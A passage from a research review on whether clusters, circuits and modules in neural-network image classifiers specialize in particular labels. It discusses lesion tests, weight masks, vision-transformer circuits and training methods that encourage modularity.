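|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.03 / 0.69 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.63 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.27 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 1.03 / 0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.49 / 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.88 |
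| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.13 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.97 |

Only two of the 20 combined statistics are significantly above chance, both for weight-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks. All 20 effects are below 1, so removing a cluster usually affected the labels more evenly than removing a random group did.

VGG-16 is a particularly clear case because the range across labels was smaller for its clusters than for random groups, even though the clusters were more important. Greater damage would normally leave more room for differences between labels.

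The CIFAR-10 statistic can be as high as 2.12 with an effect of only 0.41 because one random group with a very large range can lower a cluster's effect while barely changing its rank. Suppose 18 random groups have a range of 1 point and one has a range of 60. A cluster with a range of 2 points ranks second out of 20, which contributes 2.59 to the combined statistic. But the random groups average 4.1 points, so the cluster's effect is only 0.66. The high statistic could also come from a minority of clusters that really favour some labels, while most do not. The statistic stayed near 2 when Hod and colleagues used 8 or 12 clusters, so it probably isn't a fluke, and the CIFAR-10 clusters would be worth examining one by one.

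### Shared features without shared labels

Hod and colleagues tested whether a cluster's neurons respond to the same visual features by optimizing a picture to excite the whole cluster as strongly as possible. If one picture can excite all the neurons, they probably respond to related things. Clusters scored higher than random groups on this measure in most of the networks, though not in the small convolutional ones. But the networks usually didn't label these pictures more confidently than pictures made for random groups. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters perform coherent functions that aren't specific to a label.

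This result is partly to be expected for clusters based on activity, since neurons that respond to the same pictures should be easy to excite with one picture. These clusters had the highest scores in the CIFAR-10 networks. In the ImageNet networks, however, clusters based on weights alone scored about as well, which is better evidence that neurons' connections are related to the visual features they respond to.

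The negative result for labels has limits too. The range depends only on the two most extreme of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so it is a crude summary. The statistics also pool all the layers, although early layers mostly detect simple patterns useful for recognising many labels. The convolutional clusterings left out the fully connected layers near the output, where neurons that favour one label seem most likely. Golechha and colleagues split a layer of this kind, so the fully connected MNIST networks are the closest comparison. The lesion test gave no sign that the clusters in those networks favour labels, but the created pictures gave a weak sign that some do. In three of the four clusterings, significantly more clusters than expected had pictures that the network labelled with unusual confidence, although the average cluster clearly beat random groups in only one of the three.

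The appendix compares the CIFAR-10 networks with versions trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights, but it gives identical figures for the lesion test and the created pictures. These measure different things, so at least one set of figures must be a copying error. If the figures belong to the lesion test, clusters in those networks had a slightly larger range across labels than random groups in three of the four clusterings. The code is public, so someone could rerun the test.

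### Grouping neurons by what they do

*Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) began a line of work that groups neurons with similar connections to the layers before and after them. The first experiments used synthetic data and statistics on Japanese municipalities, so they provide no evidence about image labels.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, did test how groups of units relate to labels, using a network that sorted drawings into ten shapes. They replaced the outputs of each group with their averages and measured how much each shape's score changed. Replacing one group in the second hidden layer mainly changed the score for "ribbon", but replacing another changed the scores for "rectangle", "heart", "cross" and "diamond". A group in the first hidden layer responded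 to an area near the left and right edges of the image. That area usually contains part of the outline of a rectangle or ribbon and is usually empty in a drawing of two lines, so the group helps the network recognize all three. They did not compare the groups with random ones.

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, grouped neurons by correlation instead. For a network trained on MNIST, she described each hidden neuron by its correlation with every pixel and with the score for every digit, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups. When four groups were left, one was associated mainly with 0. Another correlated positively with the scores for 2 and 6 and negatively with those for 0, 4 and 9, and a third correlated positively with the scores for 0, 4 and 6. Because the descriptions included the digit scores, the method could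 have found a separate group for each digit or set of digits, but it found overlapping mixtures.

Whether a search finds groups of neurons for particular labels may depend on how it measures similarity between neurons. Lange and colleagues compared four measures and a rescaled version of each. Two compare what drives the neurons, such as whether their outputs rise and fall together across pictures. The other two compare how the neurons affect the network's scores or its error. The two kinds of measure gave very different groups in the same layer. For example, two neurons might both detect a loop, but one raises the score for 6 and the other raises the score for 8. They would be grouped together based on what drives them, but not based on how they affect the scores.

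Hod and colleagues clustered neurons by what activates them, so it makes sense that neurons in a cluster share features more than labels. Grouping neurons by their effects on the class scores would be a fairer way to look for label clusters. Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by effect but did not test the groups label by label. Much of the structure in these groups was present before training, so such a test would need untrained networks as a control.

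These are all fairly old results from fully connected and convolutional networks. Zhang's 2026 study measured the modularity of a newer vision transformer, but its score measures how the network divides into groups, not which labels each group serves. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports a more positive result outside image classification. A single network, trained with sparse weights on five rules for calculating with binary sequences, developed a partly separate set of weights for each rule. Keeping only one rule's weights preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and reduced it on the others. But those rules are separate tasks, whereas a classifier's labels are competing answers to the same question, so a classifier is less likely to develop separate weights for them.

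## How far the circuits for different labels overlap

Most of the clusters that researchers found in ordinary classifiers did not favour particular labels. Other researchers have started with a label instead, found the weights or connections that the network needs for it, and compared these with what it needs for other labels. This tests more directly whether labels have separate circuits, because it doesn't depend on a choice of clusters. The results depend heavily on the size of the parts that a researcher counts.

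### Learning which weights to keep

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) finds the weights for a task by training a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. The weights stay frozen, so training can only select from weights the network already has.

Training works by small adjustments, and nothing lies between 0 and 1 in a mask. The method therefore adjusts the probability of keeping each weight:

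1. Give each weight an adjustable number l. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). Every l starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9.
2. For each batch of pictures, draw random masks. For each weight, calculate s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)), where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and keep the weight if s is above 0.5.
3. Run the masked network and nudge every l in the direction that would reduce the errors. For this step only, treat the mask as if it contained the smooth values s instead of 0s and 1s.
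4. Add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant α times the sum of all the l values. This pushes every l down equally hard.
5. At the end, keep the weights with a probability above 0.5.

The formula in step 2 gives the intended probability because s is above 0.5 exactly when U₁ > U₂^(eˡ). For a given U₂, this has probability 1 − U₂^(eˡ). Averaging over U₂ gives 1 − 1/(eˡ + 1), which equals σ(l).

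The mask keeps a weight if deleting it would cause enough errors to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. To set α, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the whole task and raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it slightly. The mask has to either keep or delete each weight entirely, because fractional values would rescale the weights, which could change what the network computes.

Deleting weights can also change what a network computes, and masks can even get useful behaviour out of random weights. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues applied their masks to roughly half of a network and left the other half whole. If masking had changed the computation, the two halves should no longer have worked together. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case, including a CIFAR-10 classifier. The masks were also repeatable. Two masks trained separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10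 labels had an average Jaccard index of 0.93 (the number of weights kept by both masks divided by the number kept by at least one).

### Weights instead of neurons

Csordás and colleagues study weights because they regard neurons as little more than wires. Two labels can use the same neurons but different weights, as a small imagined layer shows. Four neurons detect a blue background, a road, a boxy shape and a sleek shape. Each outputs 1 if it finds its feature and 0 if it doesn't. These are the weights from the detectors to the four labels:

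| | Ship | Truck | Airplane | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue background | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Road | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Boxy shape | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sleek shape | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A picture of a ship has a blue background and a boxy shape, so "ship" scores 2, "truck" and "airplane" score 0, and "automobile" scores −2. All four labels use all four detectors, so a researcher who counted detectors would find complete overlap, while one who counted weights would find none, because each weight leads to only one label.

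In a network's last layer, this kind of exclusivity is trivial, because each weight leads to one label's output neuron by design. Exclusive weights are more interesting in the earlier layers, which detect features.

### Leaving one label out

To look for weights that only one label uses, Csordás and colleagues tested a simple CIFAR-10 network with four layers of filters and about 390,000 weights, and ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93 percent accuracy. For each network, they trained a control mask on all ten labels and ten more masks that each left out a different label. The mask trained without ships, for example, should not keep a weight used only for ships. All eleven masks kept the last-layer weights that the control mask had selected, so any difference between masks had to come from the feature detectors.

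Accuracy on the missing label fell by 40 to 60 percent in the simple network and by almost 100 percent in ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other labels fell only slightly, and Csordás and colleagues think this small drop could be noise from the random masks. The result surprised them because they had expected image classifiers to rely heavily on shared features.

Without the weights for "airplane", the network labelled airplanes as birds and ships, probably because all three often appear against blue. Cats and dogs were also closely related, and removing the exclusive weights for one even improved accuracy on the other. Trucks and automobiles were another such pair. If someone deletes the "airplane" column in the imagined layer, an airplane likewise scores 0 for both "ship", which shares its background, and "automobile", which shares its shape. Removing the exclusive weights takes away what distinguishes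 a label from its neighbours but leaves the features they share.

These drops in accuracy don't measure how many weights are exclusive to one label, because deleting a handful of weights could ruin accuracy on a label if everything else depended on them. Csordás and colleagues give no count for CIFAR-10. They prefer to rely on accuracy because it is unclear how much sharing to expect.

The deleted weights also may not be exclusive to one label. When a mask's training pictures include no ships, "ship" is always the wrong answer. If the loss still counts the ship score, as it would by default, deleting weights that raise this score lowers the loss. Training could therefore delete a weight that helps a little with airplanes but raises the ship score a lot, even though the network uses it for both labels. Removing the ship score from the loss would eliminate this effect. If accuracy on ships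 still dropped, that would be better evidence that some weights are needed only for ships.

Without dropout, the drops in the simple network were roughly 30 to 40 percent smaller. Dropout also makes clusters more distinct, which Csordás and colleagues see as consistent with this result. However, dropout could increase both the clustering and the number of exclusive weights without putting each label's exclusive weights in a separate cluster.

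### When networks share weights

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network shares weights between similar tasks and separates them for different ones. They used arithmetic, where it is clear which tasks are the same, and trained one network to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Sharing also depended on the network's size, and networks with too little capacity for their task tended to share more.

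Csordás and colleagues gave another network two additions to do, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. They presented only one pair of numbers at a time, so the network could have used the same weights for both, but it learned addition twice. When they deleted every weight in the mask for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 20 percent, while accuracy on the second was still 94 percent. The method can detect sharing when it exists, because the masks for the two sums overlapped almost completely in the middle layers after they edited the network so that both sums reached those layers in the same form.

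They concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. In an image classifier, all labels use the same pixels and each has its own output. This suggests that labels will share the most weights in the layers near the pixels, and that exclusive weights will mostly appear in later layers. The small network of Golechha and colleagues has only sixteen filters for ten labels, so it probably has much less room for exclusive weights than ResNet-110.

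### Connections in vision transformers

Żukowska and colleagues looked for each label's circuit in two much larger models. One is ViT-B, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The other is a version of OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with each label's name.

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. Two kinds of component add their output to these lists. Attention heads pass information between patches, and MLP blocks, small fully connected networks, process each patch separately. Every later component can use what earlier ones have added. In this study, a connection is one component's contribution to the input of a later one.

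To find the circuit for "zebra", for example, the method deletes connections one at a time, as ACDC does, and judges each deletion by how much the score for "zebra" changes. A deleted connection carries the signal from a copy of the photograph with the zebra painted out. Because contributions simply add up, a program can replace any one of them:

input to a component = sum of zebra signals on connections in the circuit + sum of painted-over signals on all other connections

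To save time, Żukowska and colleagues treat all the attention heads in a layer as sharing one input. With 12 layers of 12 heads, as in ViT-B, this gives 2,041 possible connections, compared with 11,611 if every head had its own input.

In ViT-B, the circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy on their labels with less than 10 percent of the connections, at most about 200. A faster method that estimates the importance of all connections from gradients needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. So recognizing one label depends on a fairly small part of the model, at least when the other connections carry signals from the same scene without the object.

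Circuits for related labels overlapped more. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi, Pembroke and Cardigan, shared much more with each other than with the circuit for "revolver". The revolver circuit was most similar to those for "rifle" and "assault rifle".

Circuits from repeated runs for the same label matched only partly, and connections from attention heads varied the most. But 34.5 percent of the connections, pooled over ten labels, appeared in at least 90 percent of a label's runs. Żukowska and colleagues also compared labels using only the connections that appeared in every run. Dog breeds still shared far more of these with each other than with unrelated labels, so chance matches among unstable connections don't explain the similarity between related labels.

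They next extracted circuits for telling two labels apart, using pictures of both. Most connections in these circuits also appeared in both labels' separate circuits. However, a connection counted as belonging to a label if it appeared in any of that label's runs, of which there were up to 20. A connection that appeared only once for each label therefore counted as shared, which makes the overlap look larger. Counting only connections that appeared in most of a label's runs would be a stricter test.

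Painting out the object leaves the background the same in both versions of the picture, so a connection that carries only background information has the same signal in both, and the program deletes it. If airplanes and ships share a detector for blue backgrounds, as the mistakes in the CIFAR-10 experiment suggest, this method would probably miss it. For the same reason, the overlap between the corgi circuits mostly reflects the dogs rather than their backgrounds.

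### Features that several labels share

Circuits for different labels seem to overlap because the labels have visual features in common. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) trace these features without starting from a label. Their method begins with neurons that respond more strongly to a given picture than to about 99 percent of other pictures. It links each of these to a neuron in the next layer if setting the first neuron to zero strongly reduces the second neuron's output and the two share many of the pictures that excite them most. It then repeats this from the new neurons until it finds no more links.

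One photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. In ResNet-50, a single circuit for wheels was active for tanks, minibuses and moving vans, and another responded to the radiating patterns of both daisies and peacocks. Daisies and peacocks are unrelated, so a list of related labels would not predict every shared circuit.

Kwon and colleagues checked that these circuits affect the answer by setting all the neurons in a picture's circuits to zero. Across four networks, this lowered the output score by an average of 8.6 points, from about 18. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.35 points. They don't report how much of each label's circuits consists of shared features, but the wheel circuit is an example of a part that labels would share.

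In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) measured overlap between groups of labels. They used a vision transformer trained to sort pictures into the 100 labels of CIFAR-100, which form 20 broader groups such as "fish" and "insects". For each group, they scored neurons by the ratio of their activity on the group's pictures to their activity on pictures in general. (The printed formula has this ratio upside down, probably because of a misprint.) They then removed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on the group fell by a set amount.

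On average, this selected 12.5 percent of the neurons in the MLP blocks, so two unrelated selections of that size would share about one neuron in eight by chance. Similar groups shared more. The neurons for insects overlapped heavily with those for other invertebrates, and removing the neurons for fish, aquatic mammals or reptiles also tended to reduce accuracy on the other two. However, removing the neurons for one group could hurt accuracy on a second group more than removing the second group's neurons hurt accuracy on the first. Differences in the size of the selections could explain this, since a small set of neurons can lie mostly inside a larger one.

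As a control, Pochinkov and colleagues selected neurons in the same way from an untrained model with random weights, and the overall pattern of overlap was quite similar to the trained model's. This makes sense because fish and aquatic mammals both appear in blue water, and blue pictures will excite some of the same neurons whatever the weights are. Overlap in activity therefore partly reflects how similar the pictures are. Training did change some details, though. For example, the two groups of vehicles overlapped little in the untrained model and considerably more in the trained one, which is better evidence that the model had learned to use the same neurons for both.

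### Smaller parts overlap less

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested how much the measured overlap depends on the size of the parts, using circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, those for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Removing the components that appeared in only one of two circuits usually harmed other tasks about as much as their own, except for addition. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, and the circuits barely overlapped except for two sets of science questions. But the neurons varied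 greatly between examples of the same task. In a typical case, neurons that appeared for at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9 percent of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6 percent for the larger components. A second way of scoring importance gave the same contrast between components and neurons, but the two methods' component circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23.

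The exact numbers from the six language tasks probably don't carry over to image classifiers with ten labels, but the effect of size should. Each connection in the vision-transformer circuits carries 768 numbers for every patch, so two labels can share a connection but use different numbers in it. A single weight in the CIFAR-10 network carries one signal to one neuron, so it is more likely that only one label depends on it. The corgi circuits and the exclusive weights for "airplane" are therefore compatible findings, because they concern parts of very different sizes.

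A claim that circuits are "disjoint" could therefore be true or false for the same network, depending on whether a researcher counts weights or whole components. A useful test on CIFAR-10 would extract circuits for all ten labels, using parts of several sizes, with repeated runs and random circuits for comparison. Csordás and colleagues have published their code, and their simple network is small enough to make this practical.

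### Exclusive weights without a cluster

A label can depend completely on exclusive weights even if it shares nearly all of its circuit. Suppose the circuits for "truck" and "automobile" each contain 100 weights and have 95 in common, giving a Jaccard index of 95/105, or 0.90. If the five weights found only in the truck circuit carry the evidence that separates trucks from automobiles, deleting them could reduce accuracy on trucks to nearly zero and would not affect accuracy on automobiles. A leave-one-out test would then show a large effect even though the network shares most of its computation between the two labels.

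The exclusive weights don't have to be close together either. In the imagined layer with four detectors, all sixteen weights are exclusive, and each has a size of 1. Any division into two clusters, with two detectors and two labels in each, puts eight weights inside the clusters and eight between them. Clusterability is therefore 0.5, the chance level for two clusters. There would be no clusters for a clustering program to find, although the circuits for the four labels share no weights.

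Switching off neurons would also miss the exclusive weights. Removing the detector for blue backgrounds takes one piece of evidence from each of the four labels. The same is true of every other detector, so no group of detectors belongs to one label. This is one way a network could have weights for particular labels even though removing a cluster in the lesion tests usually affected labels fairly evenly.

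In a deeper network, a label's exclusive weights could also be spread over many layers, with a few in each. They would then connect mainly to shared neurons and rarely to each other. A cluster needs strong connections among its own neurons, but weights can be useful for only one label without forming such connections.

Pochinkov and colleagues divided the 3,072 MLP neurons in each layer of their vision transformer into 96 equal clusters with similar incoming weights, then checked which clusters contained the neurons selected for each group of labels. If the selection were 12.5 percent of a layer's neurons and matched the clusters perfectly, it would consist of 12 whole clusters. The selected neurons were more concentrated in certain clusters than they were in the untrained model, especially in the early layers, but the match was only partial.

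## How much separation makes modules specialize

The clusters of Golechha and colleagues had a clusterability of 0.99, yet they specialized in labels no more than the clusters in an ordinary network. A result at one degree of separation can't show whether the clusters needed to be even more separate or separation was the wrong thing to change. To find out, researchers have to vary the number of connections between the parts of a network and measure what each part does.

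### Two modules and two digits

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) studies how separation affects specialization in a very small network with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module receives its own picture of an MNIST digit. Every neuron connects to all the others in its module, but only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules exists. The network processes the pictures over two to five time steps, so the modules can exchange signals along the way.

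If the two digits are both even or both odd, the network must output the first digit. Otherwise, it must output the second. For a 4 and an 8 the answer is 4, and for a 4 and a 7 it is 7. The networks also learn the reverse rule, which keeps the two digits equally important. An obvious way to divide the work is for each module to recognize its own digit and send the other only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

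Béna and Goodman measure structural separation with Q, the share of connections inside the modules minus the share expected if someone rewired the network at random. For two equal modules this is:

Q = (1 − p) ÷ 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when all possible connections exist, and it approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear.

| Connections each way, out of 625 | p | Share of connections inside modules | Q |
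|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 125 | 20% | 83% | 0.33 |
| 69 | 11% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 99.8% | 0.498 |

### Three ways to measure specialization

A module could be specialized in the sense that it holds information about only one digit, that only one digit depends on it, or that only one digit affects its activity. Béna and Goodman test all three:

- **Probing.** They freeze the network and train a second, separate network to name one of the digits from one module's output.
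- **Ablation.** They train a new readout to name the digits from both modules together, then blank out one module and see how much accuracy falls for each digit.
- **Correlation.** They hold one digit fixed while the other varies, and check how similar the module's activity stays.

Each measure gives a module one score per digit, rescaled so that 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose a probe on the first module identifies the first digit with 91 percent accuracy and the second with 28 percent. Chance is 10 percent, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the module's preference for the first digit is the difference, 0.7. If the second module has the opposite preference, −0.7, the network's specialization is half the difference between the two preferences, or 0.7. If both modules preferred the first digit equally, specialization would be 0, because they wouldn't be dividing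 the digits between them.

On all three measures, specialization is weak even when Q is above 0.4, a level researchers would normally call very modular, and rises sharply only as Q gets close to 0.5. At a Q of 0.4, only about 11 percent of the possible connections between the modules remain.

Even a perfect score here would not show class specialization, because a module that handled only the first picture would still have to recognize all ten digits.

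### Why strong separation can have so little effect

Cutting 89 percent of the connections leaves the modules entangled because the remaining 69 can still carry a lot of information. Four on/off signals are enough to identify which of the ten digits a module has seen, and these connections carry graded signals at several time steps. The task requires only one bit, but nothing in the training penalizes sending more.

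The network can also benefit from sending more information between modules. In this design, each module produces its own answer and the network uses the more confident one. Béna and Goodman found that one module often ended up determining most of the network's answers, which required it to have information about both digits. They point out that determining the answer and supplying context are arguably different roles, although their measures of specialization don't capture this difference.

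This helps explain the puzzle of the CIFAR-10 clusters. Judged by the share of connections inside the modules, a clusterability of 0.99 corresponds to about six connections each way in the table, or a Q of 0.49. That is close to the maximum, where specialization rose sharply in Béna and Goodman's network. The comparison is rough, because clusterability uses squared weights, and the clustered network had many very weak connections between clusters rather than a few normal ones. The difference in input is probably more important. In Béna and Goodman's network, a module can learn about the other picture only through the connections between modules. But all four CIFAR-10 clusters receive information about the whole picture, and they would still receive it if the connections between them were cut.

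Béna and Goodman also tested modules that share their inputs. Specialization was much lower and depended mainly on module size, appearing when a module had too few neurons to recognize both digits by itself. If the same holds for the CIFAR-10 network, its clusters need to be smaller, rather than more separate, to specialize. Someone could test this by keeping clusterability at 0.99, shrinking the clusters from sixteen neurons to eight or four, and comparing the results with ordinary networks of the same sizes.

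Work on other kinds of network also finds that a divided structure isn't enough to make modules specialize. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* studies simple linear modules mathematically and stresses that a modular design doesn't guarantee specialization. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, a recurrent network with two predefined groups of neurons had to remember two independent things. The groups responded to a mixture of both unless training explicitly reduced the information shared between the groups.

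### Separable data and tight limits

Specialization also depends on the data. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two pictures showed the same digit. When the digits often matched, the modules did not specialize, since each digit was a good predictor of the other. Specialization was stronger when the two modules received letters from separate sets instead. Photographs are probably closer to the case where the digits often match. Ships usually appear with water and trucks with roads, so the features that a network could assign to different modules tend to appear together.

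Limiting resources increased specialization, because a module with plenty of spare capacity can do all the work itself. Modules specialized more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them, and when their outputs had to pass through a bottleneck of only five neurons. A shared readout also increased specialization and made extreme limits less necessary.

These results come from one family of toy networks with two modules, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their measures would miss a function spread across both modules. The general pattern seems likely to hold in image classifiers, but the degree of separation needed for specialization may be quite different.

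### Specialization changes along the way

Specialization also changed while the network was processing a single pair of pictures. With many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. If the pictures were noisy, so that each time step brought new information, it kept falling. In another experiment, where the digits appeared at random times, both modules came to specialize in whichever digit was visible alone, then shifted towards their own digits once both had appeared. A single specialization score for a module can therefore miss changes over time.

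Most image classifiers process a picture in one pass, but their specialization can change from layer to layer. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* trained a network with three hidden layers on five calculation rules and varied the strength of a penalty on its weights. It scored each layer by how specific its important weights were to a single rule. Without the penalty, the three layers' median scores after training were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. With a moderate penalty, the last layer reached 0.88, while the first stayed comparatively unspecialized. Doubling the penalty did not raise the last layer's score further. A penalty that shrinks weights without setting them to zero had a much weaker effect.

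In this network, specialization grew towards the output, whereas in Béna and Goodman's it faded as processing went on. The position of the inputs and outputs probably explains the difference, as Csordás and colleagues found for shared weights. Béna and Goodman's modules start with separate pictures and then exchange information, while this network uses the same inputs for all five rules and has a separate output for each. An image classifier is more like this network, so its later layers are the better place to look for specialization.

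### Charging for long connections

A researcher doesn't have to choose the modules or the number of connections in advance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, propose Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which gives every neuron a position in space and charges for connections by length:

loss = usual penalty for errors + λ × sum over connections of (length × absolute weight)

For the same weight, the penalty on a connection to a neuron five times as far away is five times as large. (The full formula also has a small penalty on each neuron's bias, a constant added to its input.) Training therefore removes connections that don't help much, starting with the long ones. Every so often, the program also swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, if this shortens the wiring. A swap doesn't change the network's outputs, but it can improve layouts that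 small adjustments to the weights can't.

On simple formulas, the resulting networks closely followed the structure of the problem. When one output depended on two of the inputs and another output on the other two, the network split into two separate parts. When the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the network computed each square once and used it in every output that needed it, instead of splitting.

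Labels in an image classifier seem closer to the example with shared squares, and the MNIST result fits this. Accuracy was 98.0 percent, compared with 98.5 percent without the method, so the network made about a third more mistakes. But it became much sparser and ignored the pixels near the edge, which are always blank. Most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that the network recognizes a digit partly by which patterns are absent. The outputs for 1 and 7 moved next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. Liu and colleagues don't report separate modules for different digits, and they didn't run lesion tests for each label.

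Liu and colleagues found clearly separate modules in a network that performed addition modulo 59. Three parallel modules contributed to the answer, and removing any one cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. They compare this to voting. The modules were easy to see in the network's connections, but they all worked on the same problem, and there is no sign that each had its own set of answers.

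### Branches collect kinds of feature

Some image classifiers have branches, parts that run side by side for a few layers with no connections between them. This brief but complete separation produces specialization. *Branch Specialization* examined the smallest branch in several layers of InceptionV1. In one early layer, this branch has 32 of the 256 neurons but contains all nine of the detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. The odds of this happening by chance are less than one in 100 million. The next layer's smallest branch contains all the curve detectors and an unusually large share of the detectors for eyes, fur and boundaries. The smallest branch in a later layer seems to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry.

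These branches also use larger filters than their neighbours, which might attract certain features, but filter size can't be the whole explanation. According to the article, the two early layers contain similar features and have the same filter sizes, yet colour gathers in the branch of one and curves in the branch of the other.

The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. If the first layer of a branch happens to detect some curves, the second layer can build circles and spirals from them, which makes it more useful for the first layer to detect curves. Branches may also build on a division that would exist without them. In a version of InceptionV1 whose first two layers have no branches, the strongest pattern in the weights between these layers still separates colour from black and white. In a small network whose first layer was split into four branches, the branches differed in both colour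 and how fine a level of detail they detected.

None of these specialities corresponds to a label, and switching off the curve branch would presumably reduce accuracy on many labels. The pattern is much less clear in the later layers of AlexNet, where labels should matter more. The article describes dozens of small groups of neurons there, each assigned to one branch or the other, but notes that they might be noise. Clear specialization mostly occurs when a branch is a small part of its layer, which fits Béna and Goodman's finding about tight limits.

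### Faces and objects

Structural separation does not guarantee specialization, as Béna and Goodman showed, and a network can also specialize without it. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a single network, with no divisions built into its design, both to recognize individual faces and to categorize objects. After training, it had separate sets of filters for the two tasks, and removing the filters for faces selectively damaged face recognition. Dobs and colleagues also found this kind of division for some other categories, to varying degrees.

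Face recognition and object recognition benefit little from sharing features. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects were poor at recognizing faces, and vice versa. Telling two people apart requires detecting small differences in shapes that all faces have, while the differences between a chair and a dog are much cruder.

The ten labels of CIFAR-10 are much less promising for specialization than a combination of face and object recognition, where a detail that distinguishes two people's noses doesn't help to tell a chair from a dog. Separate clusters for automobiles and trucks would both have to learn wheels, and because the labels compete, evidence for one label also counts against others.

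If CIFAR-10 clusters did specialize, the most natural division would be between groups of labels, such as the six animals and the four vehicles, because each group has many features that aren't needed to classify the other.

### Making modules compete

In 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun tested the clusterability loss in larger classifiers, along with a method that separates modules by how the network uses them. They trained a convolutional network on 100 ImageNet labels and divided one of its hidden layers into four modules. For each picture, their method keeps the output of the module that responds most strongly and sets the other three to zero. The method's loss rewards having one clearly strongest module per picture and using the modules roughly equally overall, without assigning labels to them.

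This can start a feedback loop. A module that responds slightly more to dogs receives more dog pictures, and the errors on those pictures adjust only that module's neurons. With the clusterability loss, by contrast, all the clusters contribute to every answer and learn from every picture.

Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialization by how much an image's label reveals about which module responds most strongly. The measure is 0 if the label reveals nothing and 1.39 if each label has one module that always responds most strongly and the four modules are used equally. They also removed modules and compared how much accuracy fell on the removed module's "own" labels, those for which it usually responded most strongly, with how much it fell on other labels.

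| | Ordinary | Clusterability loss | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Information between label and module | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy lost on own labels | 32.2 points | 37.4 points | 22.4 points |
| Accuracy lost on other labels | 21.6 points | 15.5 points | 11.4 points |
| Difference | 10.6 points | 21.9 points | 11.0 points |

The clusterability loss made almost no difference on the information measure, while competition made a very large one. This supports the negative conclusion that Golechha and colleagues reached in July 2025, with more labels and a larger network. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100.

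The removal test is less favourable to competition. With competition, the difference between own and other labels was hardly larger than in the ordinary network, and the clusterability loss gave the largest difference. In the next layer, competition gave the largest difference, at 18.2 points, compared with 13.9 for the clusterability loss and 6.8 for the ordinary network. The results of the two tests may differ partly because the information measure favours competition. It depends on which module is most active, and only competition trains the network to make one module clearly more active than the others.

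The high figure for the clusterability loss may also be misleading because a few modules owned most of the labels. Suppose one module owns 90 of the 100 labels, and removing it lowers accuracy by 40 points on every label, while removing any other module has no effect. Averaged over labels, removing a label's own module would lower accuracy by 36 points and removing another module would lower it by much less, even though no module matters more for some labels than for others. Rossigneux and Haroun note the imbalance, and comparing each module's effect across labels would show how much it matters.

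When modules formed through competition, labels from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. Specialization was strongest in the last hidden layer, while forcing a choice between modules in the first hidden layer reduced accuracy. The method also worked in ResNet-18 and in a small vision transformer, where the information measure rose from 0.07 to 1.12 and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

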